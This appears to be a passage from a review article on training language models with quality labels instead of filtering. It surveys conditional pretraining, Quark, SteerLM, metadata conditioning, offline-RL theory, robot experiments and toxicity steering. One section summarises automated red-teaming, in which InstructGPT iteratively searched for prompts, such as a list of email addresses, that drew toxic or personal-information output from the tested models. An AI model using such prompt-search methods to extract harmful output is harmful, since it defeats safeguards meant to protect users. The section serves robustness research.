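They also compared labels with filtering. On the same task, a model that imitated only the successful games reached 69.9%, almost as good as the labelled model. On simulated robots, where data were plentiful, the labelled model averaged 56.1 points and one that imitated only the best tenth of the data averaged 56.7. But with only 1% of a large Atari dataset, the labelled model did better than every filtered version in three of four games. In Breakout, it scored 267.5, compared with 28.5 for imitating the best tenth. The drawback of filtering language data is also greatest when text is scarce.

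### Labels in pretraining

Korbak and colleagues brought labels for unwanted content into pretraining, and most later work on the subject cites their experiment. It was small even for 2023. The models had 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and each trained on 3.3 billion tokens.

They tried to prevent three kinds of output. The table shows how they labelled each segment.

| Unwanted output | Training text | Scorer | What counts as good |
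|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic language | 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a mixed collection | Detoxify, a classifier | A chance of being toxic below about 0.06% |
| Personal information | 1.95 million documents from the Pile | Scrubadub, which uses pattern rules and a name recogniser | Nothing detected |
| Untidy Python | 1.5 million files from GitHub | A checker for Python's official style guide, PEP 8 | No violations |

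Two of these scorers may not measure what a reader expects. Scrubadub's name recogniser detects any person, place or organisation, so it would probably mark "The capital of France is Paris" as bad. The style checker covers things like spacing and line length, so it can mark a function as good even if the function returns the wrong answer.

Korbak and colleagues compared conditional training with ordinary training and four other methods that use the same scores:

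- Filtering drops whole documents whose average score is too low. Training then makes repeated passes over the rest until it has used the same number of tokens.
- Unlikelihood training uses the log loss on good segments, but on bad ones it adds a loss of −α log(1 − p) for each token, which lowers the token's probability p.
- Reward-weighted regression multiplies each segment's log loss by exp(R/β), where R is the segment's score, at most zero, and β sets how much the score matters.
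- Advantage-weighted regression does the same after subtracting the model's own running estimate of the score, so a segment gains weight if it is better than expected.

The unlikelihood loss pushes down a token's score with strength α · p, where p is the probability the model gives that token, so the push is strongest on tokens the model rates as likely. In an insulting sentence, those are often ordinary words such as "the" and "you".

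Reward-weighted regression reaches its lowest loss when the model gives each text a probability proportional to p(text) · exp(R/β). This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with exp(R/β) in place of the pass rate. For toxicity, R was the negative of the probability that a sentence is toxic, and β was 1, so even a sentence that was certain to be toxic kept a weight of e⁻¹, or 37%. The weights could therefore cut the share of toxic text by a factor of 2.7 at most.

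### What the labels achieved

Korbak and colleagues measured bad output by sampling 4,096 texts from each model without a prompt, at temperature 0.7 with 90% nucleus sampling. They gave the conditionally trained model the "good" token first. The scorers that had labelled the training data also scored these samples, so the results measure how well each model met the scorer's standard, including the scorer's mistakes.

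Conditional training cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011, a 13-fold drop. It also had the lowest rate of personal information. Both were still falling when training ended.

Filtering beat training with quality labels on Python style. It was the best or second-best method for reducing bad output on all three tasks, and it needs no special token during generation. Unlikelihood training greatly reduced toxicity but did little for the other two tasks. The two weighted methods helped only slightly, as expected from the weights for toxicity.

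The comparison between labels and filtering isn't quite fair, because the filter was applied to whole documents and the labels to single sentences or lines. Korbak and colleagues found that labels at this finer level work much better than coarser ones. A document filter throws out good sentences along with bad ones and keeps some bad sentences in documents that are good on average. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from marking bad text and how much from assessing text in smaller pieces.

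To measure roughly how much general ability the models lost, Korbak and colleagues estimated the KL divergence from GPT-3 to each model on 4,096 texts generated by GPT-3, using a version of Codex instead for the code models. By this measure, filtering lost the most ability for both personal information and Python style. A filter for personal information presumably removes a lot of useful text, since so many sentences contain a name. Conditional training offered the best trade-off between general ability and avoiding unwanted text on the toxicity task, and no method beat it on both at once on the other two tasks. However, the measure favours models trained in the ordinary way, as GPT-3 was.

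More direct tests of ability gave mixed results. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, conditional training did slightly better than ordinary training. On GLUE, a set of language tasks for which the researchers fine-tuned each model separately, it came closest to ordinary training among the methods that used the scores. On the HumanEval programming problems, all of those methods did worse than ordinary training, except that filtering matched it when the models had 100 attempts at each problem. Conditional training did no better there than filtering or the two weighted methods, and sometimes did worse. The abstract's claim that conditional training maintains performance on such tasks is true of the language tests but not of the programming test.

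Samples from the conditionally trained models used a less varied vocabulary overall but repeated themselves about as little as samples from ordinary models. We would expect this from a model that draws on only part of its data. The weighted methods and unlikelihood training kept the variety but caused slightly more repetition, though none of these changes was large.

Scoring the data also takes compute. Running a network on a token takes about a third as much arithmetic as training it on that token. Detoxify is about as large as the models in this experiment, so scoring would have added roughly a third to the training compute. For a model a hundred times larger, the same scorer would add about 0.3%.

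### Prompts that bring back the bad text

The samples above were generated without user prompts, but in practice users write prompts, and some of them want bad output. Korbak and colleagues used InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, to search for prompts that would elicit bad output from the model being tested. In each of ten rounds, they gave InstructGPT four prompts, usually ones that had worked well, and it wrote twenty more. The tested model then produced 512 responses to each new prompt.

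Conditional training and filtering were the most robust methods overall. After ten rounds, the conditionally trained models still scored up to ten times better than ordinary ones on toxicity and personal information. Unlikelihood training was by far the most robust method on toxicity but the least robust on personal information. However, bad output kept increasing over the rounds for every method, with no sign of levelling off.

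Averages over all the prompts hide some failures. The worst prompt found for the ordinary toxicity model drew responses with an average toxicity of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the conditionally trained model. For personal information, the conditionally trained model did worse. The worst prompt found for it, a list of five email addresses, drew responses that scored 0.058, compared with 0.036 for the ordinary model. It did worse on Python style too (0.71 against 0.41), although that score also counts violations in the prompt itself.

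A likely reason is that the label conflicts with the rest of the prompt. In training, "good" never came before a sentence in which Scrubadub had found an email address. The model therefore has no examples of "good" followed by five addresses, and the addresses are strong evidence that more will follow.

### Labels from the start or near the end

Developers usually pretrain a model in the ordinary way and teach it preferences afterwards. To see whether this order matters, Korbak and colleagues took ordinary models that had completed 50% or 90% of pretraining and used labels for the remainder. All the models saw the same text in the same order. The scores for personal information were:

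| When labelling began | Tokens with labels | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 3.3 billion | 0.0013 |
| After 50% of training | 1.66 billion | 0.0018 |
| After 90% of training | About 300 million | 0.0023 |

The paper reports "3.3B" tokens for the last of these runs, but its set-up leaves only about 300 million. It also describes labelling from the start as two to three times as effective as labelling the last 300 million tokens, but the reported scores differ by a factor of 1.8. The gap on toxicity was also clear, and labelling from the start gave the lowest rate of bad output on all three tasks. Labelling from the start also made models harder to attack. A model trained with labels from the start took ten rounds of hostile prompts to produce personal information at the rate that a model given labels only late in training reached after one.

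Two details of the set-up put late labels at a disadvantage. An ordinary model has never seen the two label tokens, and its ability and behaviour got noticeably worse during the first 100 million tokens of training with them. This transition took up about a third of the shortest run. Korbak and colleagues also restarted the learning rate schedule, as is standard in fine-tuning. Neither detail explains why the run of 1.66 billion tokens still fell short, unless the recovery was very slow.

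Labelling the last 10% of pretraining already uses far more data than the fine-tuning runs that Korbak and colleagues cite, which used between 0.1% and 1.6% of the total. But this comparison provides little evidence about reinforcement learning, which most developers use for late training. Korbak and colleagues tried it but left out the results because it did worse than training on labelled or filtered text.

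### Labels in fine-tuning

Korbak (2024) argues in *Aligning language models with human preferences* that training with quality labels and reinforcement learning are both forms of Bayesian inference. In this view, the original model is a prior belief about which text to expect, and training updates it on evidence about what people prefer.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback maximises the average reward r minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the original model p₀. Apart from a constant, this quantity is −β times the KL divergence from the trained model to the distribution

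p₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ), rescaled to add up to 1

so that distribution is the best possible model. If the reward is the logarithm of the scorer's pass rate and β is 1, it is the same distribution that a "good" label requests. Setting β to 0.5 squares the pass rates, and in the ten-answer example the shares become 95.1% good, 4.8% careless and 0.04% false. Developers who use reinforcement learning can therefore push as far as they like by lowering β, whereas a single label applies the pass rates once.

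If the model from the example writes new answers after "good" and the same scorer labels them for a second round of training, the result is again 95.1% good.

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) repeatedly samples text from the model, scores it, and sorts it by score into five equal groups, each with its own token. It trains the model on all five groups, with a penalty that keeps it close to the original model, and then generates the next samples after the best group's token. Because the groups are based on rank, the best group keeps getting better as the model improves, and nobody has to choose a threshold.

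The Quark paper compares its method with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on GPT-2 Large, using prompts likely to lead to offensive text. Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, scored the text. With 25 continuations per prompt, the original GPT-2 produced at least one toxic text for 52.0% of the prompts, PPO for 4.4% and Quark for 3.5%. Quark's text was also closer than PPO's to what a larger GPT-2 would predict, with a perplexity of 12.5 against 14.3. The original model's perplexity was 11.3.

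Perspective supplied both the training scores and the test scores, so the human ratings matter more. People found Quark's text less toxic than the original model's. When comparing Quark with PPO, they picked each method's text as less toxic equally often on the first set of prompts (12% of the time), and picked Quark's more often on the story prompts (15% to 8%). The tie on the first set contradicts the paper's description of Quark as less toxic than every other method on both sets.

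*SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives each answer several labels. A separate model learns from human ratings to predict qualities such as helpfulness and humour, then rates a large set of answers. Fine-tuning trains the main model to write each answer given its prompt and ratings, so a user can later ask for a very helpful answer with no jokes. *HelpSteer* (2023) uses this method with ratings from 0 to 4. In that work, a 13-billion-parameter model predicted the ratings used to train a 70-billion-parameter one.

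NVIDIA, which developed the method, reported that a 43-billion-parameter SteerLM model scored 655.75 on the Vicuna benchmark, ahead of 646.25 for Guanaco 65B and 612.75 for a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained with reinforcement learning. These models differ in size and origin as well as training, so the scores can't show how much the labels contributed.

Later work found that SteerLM's answers don't always have the requested ratings. *HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that the original method doesn't enforce them. Its revised version samples several answers and trains the model toward the distribution that a reward model implies for those ratings, which amounts to enforcing Bayes' rule directly. Labelled fine-tuning can also damage a model's fluency. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024), a version of SteerLM that differed from NVIDIA's drifted far from its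 starting model and reached a very high perplexity.

In *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback*, Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023) put a bad answer and a good answer to the same question into one training text, with a word such as "Bad" or "Good" before each. The model can then learn how the two differ, which is harder when they appear in different examples. Only the answers count toward the loss. During training, they also hide up to 5% of the earlier tokens so that the model can't produce the second answer by copying the first.

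They fine-tuned models such as GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, and asked 75 people to compare summaries of Reddit posts. The table gives average preferences for accuracy, coherence and coverage, leaving out ties.

| Compared with | Preferred Chain of Hindsight | Preferred the other method |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 44.0% | 28.2% |
| Fine-tuning with one label per answer | 42.3% | 29.6% |
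| Reinforcement learning | 45.3% | 30.8% |

Judges preferred Chain of Hindsight to ordinary labels by 12.7 points and to fine-tuning on good answers alone by 15.8 points. The similar margins suggest that ordinary labels added little in the judges' view, although the judges never compared ordinary labels directly with fine-tuning on good answers. On automatic tests, ordinary labels beat fine-tuning on good answers alone, both in overlap with human summaries and in picking the better of two dialogues.

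*OpenChat* (2023) sorts fine-tuning data by source, treats the source as a coarse measure of quality, and gives each class of source its own prompt tokens. This saves the work of scoring each answer, but poor and excellent answers from the same source get the same label.

### Labels on larger models

Few researchers have repeated the 2023 pretraining comparison on larger models. Korbak and colleagues mention one early case, Google's PaLM 2. Its developers added control tokens to only a fraction of the pretraining data and got good results for toxicity.

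The closest larger study is *Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly at NVIDIA. It tests whether labels make models more capable, and doesn't measure toxicity or similar harms. A language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, rated each document on writing style, expertise, educational value, factual accuracy and efficiency. The team then put an overall rating, on a five-step scale from "low" to "high", in front of the document as ordinary text.

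A 7.5-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on about 106 billion tokens averaged 48.7 on eight tests when its training data included quality labels, and 43.1 when it didn't. Only the maths and code documents, about 15% of the data, had labels. The largest gain was on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where the score rose from 35.8 to 50.2. When Cui and colleagues continued training a model that had already seen 95 billion tokens, labels raised the average from 46.8 to 53.1. Labelled training needed up to 2.8 times less compute to reach the same score, including the compute used to rate the documents.

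The gain depended on prompting the model with the label for good text. Without a label in the prompt, a model trained with quality labels performed about the same as one trained without them, as the Bayes argument predicts.

Part of such a gain could come from the wording of the request, since a phrase that describes good text may help any model. To allow for this, Cui and colleagues tried the same requests on the ordinary model and counted its best result. In a version with short written critiques instead of ratings, the requests alone raised the ordinary model's average from 46.8 to 49.6. The model trained on critiques reached 55.7, so most of its advantage came from training.

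They also added labels late in the training of a 12-billion-parameter model, using extra maths data for the maths tests and extra code for the programming tests (HumanEval and MBPP):

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 12 trillion tokens | 82.9 | 56.7 | 43.8 | 49.1 |
| Further training, no labels | 77.9 | 60.0 | 55.2 | 62.0 |
| Further training, labels | 84.2 | 66.9 | 65.8 | 64.5 |
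| After 18 trillion tokens | 92.1 | 77.6 | 59.0 | 59.6 |
| Further training, no labels | 78.3 | 66.1 | 59.7 | 60.0 |
| Further training, labels | 87.5 | 69.6 | 70.0 | 55.3 |

Labels beat ordinary training in seven of the eight comparisons. But for the model that had seen 18 trillion tokens, the extra maths training lowered both maths scores even with labels. For that model, the labels only reduced the damage from unsuitable data.

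In fine-tuning, the gains were smaller, between 0.8 and 1.7 points on three datasets. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the data, which were already carefully selected and so varied less in quality.

None of their main comparisons uses the ratings to filter the documents. Filtering and labelling have the same optimum in theory, so we can't tell whether removing the low-rated documents would have worked as well. The small 2023 experiment is still the better evidence on this point.

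*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends labels from two tokens to 844 features of the text that follows. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into parts that ideally each match one recognisable concept. A user can request some features and rule out others.

An ordinary model has to infer from the prompt what kind of text it is continuing, so whoever writes the prompt can manipulate that inference. Castillo and colleagues point out that stating a feature directly, such as the source of the text, removes the need to infer it. But the model's predictions also depend on the rest of the prompt, so a hostile prompt could still draw bad text from the models trained with "good" and "bad" tokens.

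Castillo and colleagues therefore send the features through a separate part of the network, which the part processing the main text can read but not change. They also splice together pieces of different documents during training, so that the preceding text predicts less of what comes next and the model has to rely more on the features. Their 3-billion-parameter model followed requests more closely than comparable open models steered by prompts, and it resisted adversarial prompts that defeated those models. A 400-million-parameter version also did better than an ordinary design of the same size trained the same way. Most of these features describe what a text is about or how it is written, so the results are evidence that labels can firmly control a model, but only indirect evidence that they protect it from low-quality training text.

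## What makes a quality label work or fail?

Developers label the quality of training text for two reasons. One is to get better text from the model on request, which researchers test by putting the label for good text in the prompt. The other is to help the model learn more from the same amount of mixed-quality data, even if nobody uses the labels after training. Researchers test this by leaving the label out of the prompt and comparing the model with one trained without labels.

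The two are easy to confuse. For example, the labels Cui and colleagues used saved compute only when someone put the label in the prompt.

### Faster learning from web addresses

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig et al., 2025) introduces MeCo, a method meant mainly to speed up learning. MeCo puts the source website's address in front of each document for the first 90% of pretraining, then trains on plain documents for the last 10%. Only the document's own tokens count toward the loss.

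In models with 1.6 billion parameters trained on 160 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline, MeCo averaged 56.7 on ten sets of questions, mostly about knowledge and common sense, compared with 55.7 for ordinary training. The models were tested without web addresses. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so MeCo matched it with a third less data. MeCo needed the documents without addresses at the end of training, because a model that saw an address on every document averaged only 50.3. Each result comes from a single training run, but MeCo also beat ordinary training at three other model sizes and on two other datasets.

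The meaning of the addresses didn't matter. When Gao, Wettig and colleagues replaced each address with a random string, the average was still 56.7. A random string only shows which documents come from the same source. The model may use this to learn which sources are most useful, or it may just organise what it learns better, and the experiments don't show which. Grouping documents very broadly, by only the last part of the address (such as "org"), helped less, with an average of 56.2.

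Putting a web address at the start of the prompt also changed the quality of the same model's output. On one set of common-sense questions, with no worked examples in the prompt, it scored 54.7% without an address, 60.9% with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. Starting its random samples with Wikipedia's address also made them less toxic.

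### How fine should a quality score be?

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, tested several kinds of label by training 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. They could not reproduce MeCo's gain, possibly because their data, models and testing software differed. Adding full web addresses to 90% of the text sped up learning, but adding quality grades did not. A model trained with grades 3, 4 and 5 averaged 46.6 when the label was left empty, compared with 46.7 for ordinary training. Prompting it with the grade 5 label raised its average to 47.0.

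A follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), replaced the three grades with the classifier's original scores, written as two-digit numbers from 25 to 50. It tested the models with the label left empty, so the table shows only how the labels affected learning.

| Label in front of the training text | Average on nine tests |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Grade of 3, 4 or 5 | 46.6 |
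| Score from 25 to 50 | 47.3 |
| Full web address | 47.7 |
| The same five new tokens on every document | 47.1 |

With the finer scores, the model matched the 100-billion-token baseline after 60 billion tokens. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues conclude that labels speed up learning only if they are fine-grained.

However, the gain may have little to do with quality. The five new tokens were identical on every document, so they carried no information about its quality, yet they produced 0.4 of the 0.6-point gain. The model's patterns of attention to these tokens did come to differ with document quality, so it may have used them to store its own estimate of quality. The differences are also small, and only the set-ups that beat ordinary training were run three times each.

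The data had also already passed a quality filter. FineWeb-Edu keeps only pages graded 3 or higher, so the labels separated good pages from slightly better ones. Coarse labels might help more on an unfiltered crawl, where one grade could separate an encyclopedia article from a list of keywords. Cui and colleagues had a similar problem with carefully selected fine-tuning data, where most documents got nearly the same rating. They instead had a model compare documents in pairs, with seven comparisons per document, and ranked the documents by the results before assigning labels.

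A label can also help when it comes after the text, where nobody can use it to request text of a certain quality. The model must then predict the grade from the text before it. In this position, the three coarse grades averaged 47.1 and the fine scores 46.8. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues suspect that too much of the model's training went into predicting the exact score.

### Why a missing label can hurt

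A model trained with labels can do worse than one trained without them when the prompt has no label, especially if the prompt is short. In tests by Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, a model trained with coarse grades did about as well as one trained without labels when the prompt included five worked examples, but scored 45.8 against 46.7 when it included none. Using web addresses as labels raised the average score by 1.1 points with five examples but by only 0.2 with none.

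Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, studied this effect with artificial languages. They generated each sequence from one of 32 possible grammars, defined by choosing between two options at each of five levels of rules. A label revealed one, three or all five of these choices. They hid the labels on half of the training sequences. The table shows how often the trained models completed unlabelled sequences grammatically.

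| Choices revealed in training | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

To continue an unlabelled text, a model has to infer its label, much as it infers what kind of writer it is imitating. Higuchi and colleagues argue that training with labels makes it easier to learn what text goes with each label but gives the model less practice at inferring the label. A long prompt contains enough evidence to make that inference easy, but a short one doesn't. When they tried to identify the grammar from the models' internal activity after five tokens, they did no better than chance for models trained with three or five choices revealed.

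This explanation is incomplete. If short prompts left the model unsure of the grammar, its predictions after five tokens should have been worse, but the log loss at that position differed by at most 0.001 across the four models. The benefits are also much smaller than the harm. Partial labels added at most seven points with longer prompts, and full labels added almost nothing.

Unlabelled text made up half of the training data here but did not prevent the damage. MeCo's final stage of plain documents might work better. Gao, Wettig and colleagues found it slightly better than spreading the same amount of plain text throughout training (56.7 against 56.4), but they didn't test it on prompts as short as these.

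### Tags and junk facts

The largest gains in learning come from another artificial setting. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies, each giving facts such as a person's birthday, university and employer. They estimated that models stored about two bits of this knowledge per parameter if each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about one bit if it appeared 100 times.

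Adding seven times as much junk as useful biographies to the training data made the models store one-twentieth as much useful knowledge per parameter, even though each useful fact still appeared 100 times. Longer training reduced the damage. When each useful fact appeared 300 times, the models stored a third as much as they had from 100 appearances without junk. Even after 1,000 appearances, they stored somewhat less than they had from those 100 without junk.

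Putting a special token in front of every useful biography removed most of the harm from junk, even though nobody told the model that the token marked useful text. When each biography appeared 100 times, the token raised capacity from a twentieth to half of its level without junk. With 300 appearances, capacity matched the level reached with 100 appearances and no junk.

But the junk here was unusual because its biographies were as well written as the useful ones. They described people from a pool of 100 million, most of whom appeared once or not at all. When the junk instead repeated facts about only 1,000 people, it did no harm. The damage therefore came from the large number of details that the model had no chance to memorise, not from errors or careless writing.

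The useful and junk biographies also looked alike, so only the token showed which facts would come up again. Real web junk is often recognizable from its first few words, and in the experiments of Mohri and colleagues, large models learned to tolerate random strings without labels. So a source tag will probably help less on the web than it did on these biographies.

### Asking for quality that the data lack

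A model that learns faster still reproduces the mixture of good and bad text in its training data unless someone uses a label to ask for better text. A label only reweights the data, so a model that matched the data exactly would never write a text that is missing from it. Real models can write new texts, but that doesn't mean they can write better ones than the data contains.

Researchers have studied requests for higher quality than the training data contains mostly in agents that learn from recordings of past behaviour, each labelled with the total reward it earned. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that the reward an agent earns closely follows the reward requested up to about the highest in the data, but drops sharply when more is requested. A language model that has only seen grades up to 5 may likewise respond badly to a request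 for a 7.

Quality is also hard to request when it is rare in the data. In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) proved a limit on how far a trained agent can fall short of the result it would reach with unlimited data. The limit is proportional to 1/α, where α is the share of the data that reached the requested score. That share can shrink exponentially with the length of the task. In one of their examples, with a task of H steps, the agent learns to take the better first step only if someone requests a score that at most one recording in 10^(H/2) reaches, which is one in ten billion for a 20-step task.

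Long documents have the same problem. If each sentence independently has a 10% chance of containing a fault, only about 0.5% of 50-sentence documents are faultless, and only 0.003% of 100-sentence documents. A model would have almost no examples from which to learn a label for faultless documents, even though 90% of the sentences are fine. Labelling individual sentences avoids this, which may be one reason finer labels worked better for Korbak and colleagues.

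A model trained with labels on whole recordings also can't learn to combine the good parts of different ones. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that even unlimited data may not fix this. Suppose one group of writers always follows a good opening with a bad ending, and another writes good endings only after other openings. Then no text shows a good ending after the good opening. In simulated mazes where an agent had to combine parts of different routes, methods that estimate the value of each step did much better than methods that condition on the total score.

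Filtering has nearly the same limits. If developers keep only the best 1% of a dataset, the model learns nothing from the rest, whereas a model trained on the whole dataset with quality labels can also use what the other 99% have in common with the best examples. Brandfonbrener and colleagues therefore expect labels to work better than filtering when low-scoring examples still contain useful information. But a model that learns to produce every level of quality may need more capacity than one that learns to produce only the best.

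### When the scorer is biased

A quality label reflects whatever the scorer rewards, including traits that developers didn't intend it to reward. Suppose that 70% of the answers in the data are true, that half of the true answers are worded cautiously, and that all the false ones sound confident. Suppose also that the scorer passes 90% of confident answers and 45% of cautious ones, whether or not they are true. Then 36% of the answers labeled "good" are false, compared with 30% of all the answers. Requesting "good" answers therefore makes the model less truthful, and a larger model with more data will only match that 36% more closely.

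The scores that worked for Fan, Hashemi and colleagues come from the FineWeb-Edu classifier, which rates pages higher when they are rewritten in the style of Wikipedia. Asking a model for the highest score therefore partly means asking for that style. A filter based on the same classifier has the same bias, and it also removes the rejected text from training. Labels keep that text in training, and a user can at least leave out the request for a high score.

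### Labels that reward luck

Some labels record how a decision turned out rather than how good it was, which can badly mislead an agent. In an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, an agent chooses between a safe option that always gives a reward of 0.9 and a gamble that gives 1 a tenth of the time and otherwise 0. The recordings contain both choices equally often. Only the gamble ever gives 1, so an agent asked for a reward of 1 always gambles and averages 0.1, whereas plain imitation would average 0.5.

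Asking for 0.9 instead would fix this case, but sometimes no request works. Suppose that 10% of the demonstrators use a careful method that succeeds 90% of the time, and the rest use a careless method that succeeds 10% of the time. Each method then accounts for half of the successes. An agent asked for success therefore uses the careful method only half the time, so it succeeds in 50% of its attempts. That is better than the 18% from plain imitation, but far below the careful method's 90%.

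Brandfonbrener and colleagues also prove how much randomness a label can tolerate. With unlimited data, the agent's average score falls short of the requested one by at most

ε · (1/α + 2) · H²

Here ε is the largest chance that a step has an unusual result, and each of the H steps earns at most 1. When ε is zero, the agent gets exactly the score the user asks for. If there are ten steps and the user asks for a score that 10% of the recordings reached, the formula guarantees nothing once ε exceeds about 0.8%, because the possible shortfall is then larger than 10, the highest possible score.

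Ordinary text generation has no such randomness, since every token the model picks appears unchanged in the text. If a fixed scorer reads only the finished text, a good label can't be the result of luck. Luck matters when the label depends on something outside the text. For example, a careful post might reliably get 90 upvotes, while a wild claim gets 100 once in ten tries and none otherwise. A model trained on these posts and then asked for one with 100 upvotes will make a wild claim. Sales, clicks and predictions that happened to come true can mislead in the same way.

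Conversations are another case, because the model doesn't control what the user says next. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) lists conversation and driving among the real tasks with this kind of randomness. If the label records whether the user ended up satisfied, some bad replies will get good labels because the user was easy to please.

A fact the model can't know also acts like luck. Suppose half the writers asked for an obscure person's birthday guess a date, the other half admit they don't know, and the scorer passes only correct dates. Every answer labelled "good" then contains a date. When asked for a good answer about someone new, the model will confidently name a day and be right about once in 365 tries. A scorer that also passes honest admissions of ignorance would avoid this.

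Paster and colleagues suggest labeling each recording with the average score of a group of recordings instead of its own score. Their method groups recordings by what the agent did, in such a way that knowing the group doesn't help predict what the environment will do next. Lucky and unlucky gamblers therefore get the same label. This raised the agent's best performance from 0.57 to 0.81 in the puzzle game 2048, where 1 is the highest possible, and from 0.80 to 0.99 in Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent. A developer working with text could likewise label a post with the average upvotes of similar posts, or judge each reply in a conversation by itself.

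### A comparison on robots

Few experiments compare all the main ways of using quality scores on the same data. Yan, Gong and colleagues (2026) did so in *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining*, using models that take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. They pretrained the models on 5,000 demonstrations, about 35 hours in total, in which people steered a simulated robot arm, sometimes hesitating or taking detours. They then fine-tuned each model on 354 demonstrations of 24 new tasks and tested it on 1,200 attempts at those tasks.

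They compared plain imitation with three alternatives:

- Weighting gives movements that make more progress toward the goal a larger share of the loss.
- Filtering keeps the better half of the data and repeats it.
- Conditioning adds a quality grade from 1 to 5 to each instruction and asks for grade 5 in the tests.

Each score covered either a whole demonstration or less than a second of one. The table gives success rates for conditioning on whole demonstrations, with a score that counts reaching for an object as progress. The last column shows the average gain over plain imitation across three training runs, with its standard deviation.

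| Model | Without the 5,000 demonstrations | Plain imitation | Conditioning | Relative gain over three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 8.8% | 57.4% | 58.0% | 3.9% ± 5.8 |
| SmolVLA | 2.5% | 5.1% | 8.8% | 23.4% ± 45.4 |
| X-VLA | 6.2% | 25.8% | 27.8% | 5.6% ± 5.4 |

Conditioning beat plain imitation in six of the nine pairs of runs, tied in one and lost in two. No method was best for all three models. SmolVLA did best with conditioning, but X-VLA did better with filtering in all four matched comparisons. For π0.5, conditioning and weighting were about equal, and both beat filtering. Filtering usually worked better with scores for short stretches of a demonstration, while conditioning usually worked better with scores for whole demonstrations.

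Including the grade at test time had no consistent effect. After fine-tuning with labels, X-VLA did better without the grade in all three runs. For SmolVLA, adding the grade helped in one run and hurt in two. Much of the labels' benefit may therefore have come from better learning rather than from asking for good behaviour. Cui and colleagues found the reverse with text. Keeping the labels during fine-tuning helped in 15 of 18 comparisons, even though every fine-tuning demonstration had the same grade. Yan and colleagues suggest that a familiar input format preserves what the model learned in pretraining, which could also matter for language models.

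The choice of scorer also mattered. A simpler score, based mostly on how far the object had moved toward its goal, agreed better with human ratings of whole demonstrations than the score in the table did (rank correlations of 0.61 and 0.53). But when Yan and colleagues used the simpler score to pick short stretches for training X-VLA, the model did three points worse than when it was trained on a random half of the data.

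On a real robot, pretraining on 19,250 simulated demonstrations raised the success rate from 9.6% to 31.7% with plain imitation and to 32.5% with conditioning. Over 240 attempts each, conditioning succeeded two more times than plain imitation, which is no evidence of a difference.

These results may not carry over to text. The demonstrations were few, so discarding half of them probably did more harm than it would in a large web crawl. All the models were also fine-tuned on the target tasks before the tests, which may have hidden some of the differences between methods. The faults were mostly wasted time and clumsy movements, which a simulator can measure from the positions of objects, whereas a false statement in fluent prose is much harder for a scorer to detect.

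## Is it useful to keep bad examples and mark them as bad?

Developers who can identify bad text can either delete it or keep it and mark it as bad. Keeping it is worthwhile only if the model learns something useful from it. Large models can learn facts even from junk pages, and they may also learn to recognise bad text, which could make it easier to stop them from writing it.

### Toxic text in pretraining

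In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of OLMo-1B, a small open model, on about 20 billion tokens of C4, a cleaned web crawl. They kept the amount of clean text the same and added posts from the message board 4chan, raising the share of toxic text from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points.

A network represents more concepts than its internal activity has dimensions, so it has to store them as overlapping directions. In a toy network, Li and colleagues found that a rare pattern overlapped with other patterns more than common ones did, and that the overlap shrank as they added examples of it. They therefore hypothesize that if toxicity is rare in the training text, pushing a model away from it may disturb unrelated abilities.

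To look for this in OLMo, they trained a simple classifier on the activity of each attention head (a component that passes information between tokens) to detect toxic sentences. When 4chan text made up 25% of the training data, the classifiers' average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher, but more heads had very accurate classifiers. A few such heads are enough for the correction method, which shifts the activity of 30 heads away from toxicity while the model generates text.

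The table compares the model trained on clean text with the one trained on 10% toxic text. Both models continued prompts from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, and an automatic scorer rated the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 100. The last column gives the log loss on ordinary web text, which rises when the correction damages the model.

| Training text | Correction | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Log loss |
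|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% toxic | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 10% toxic | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

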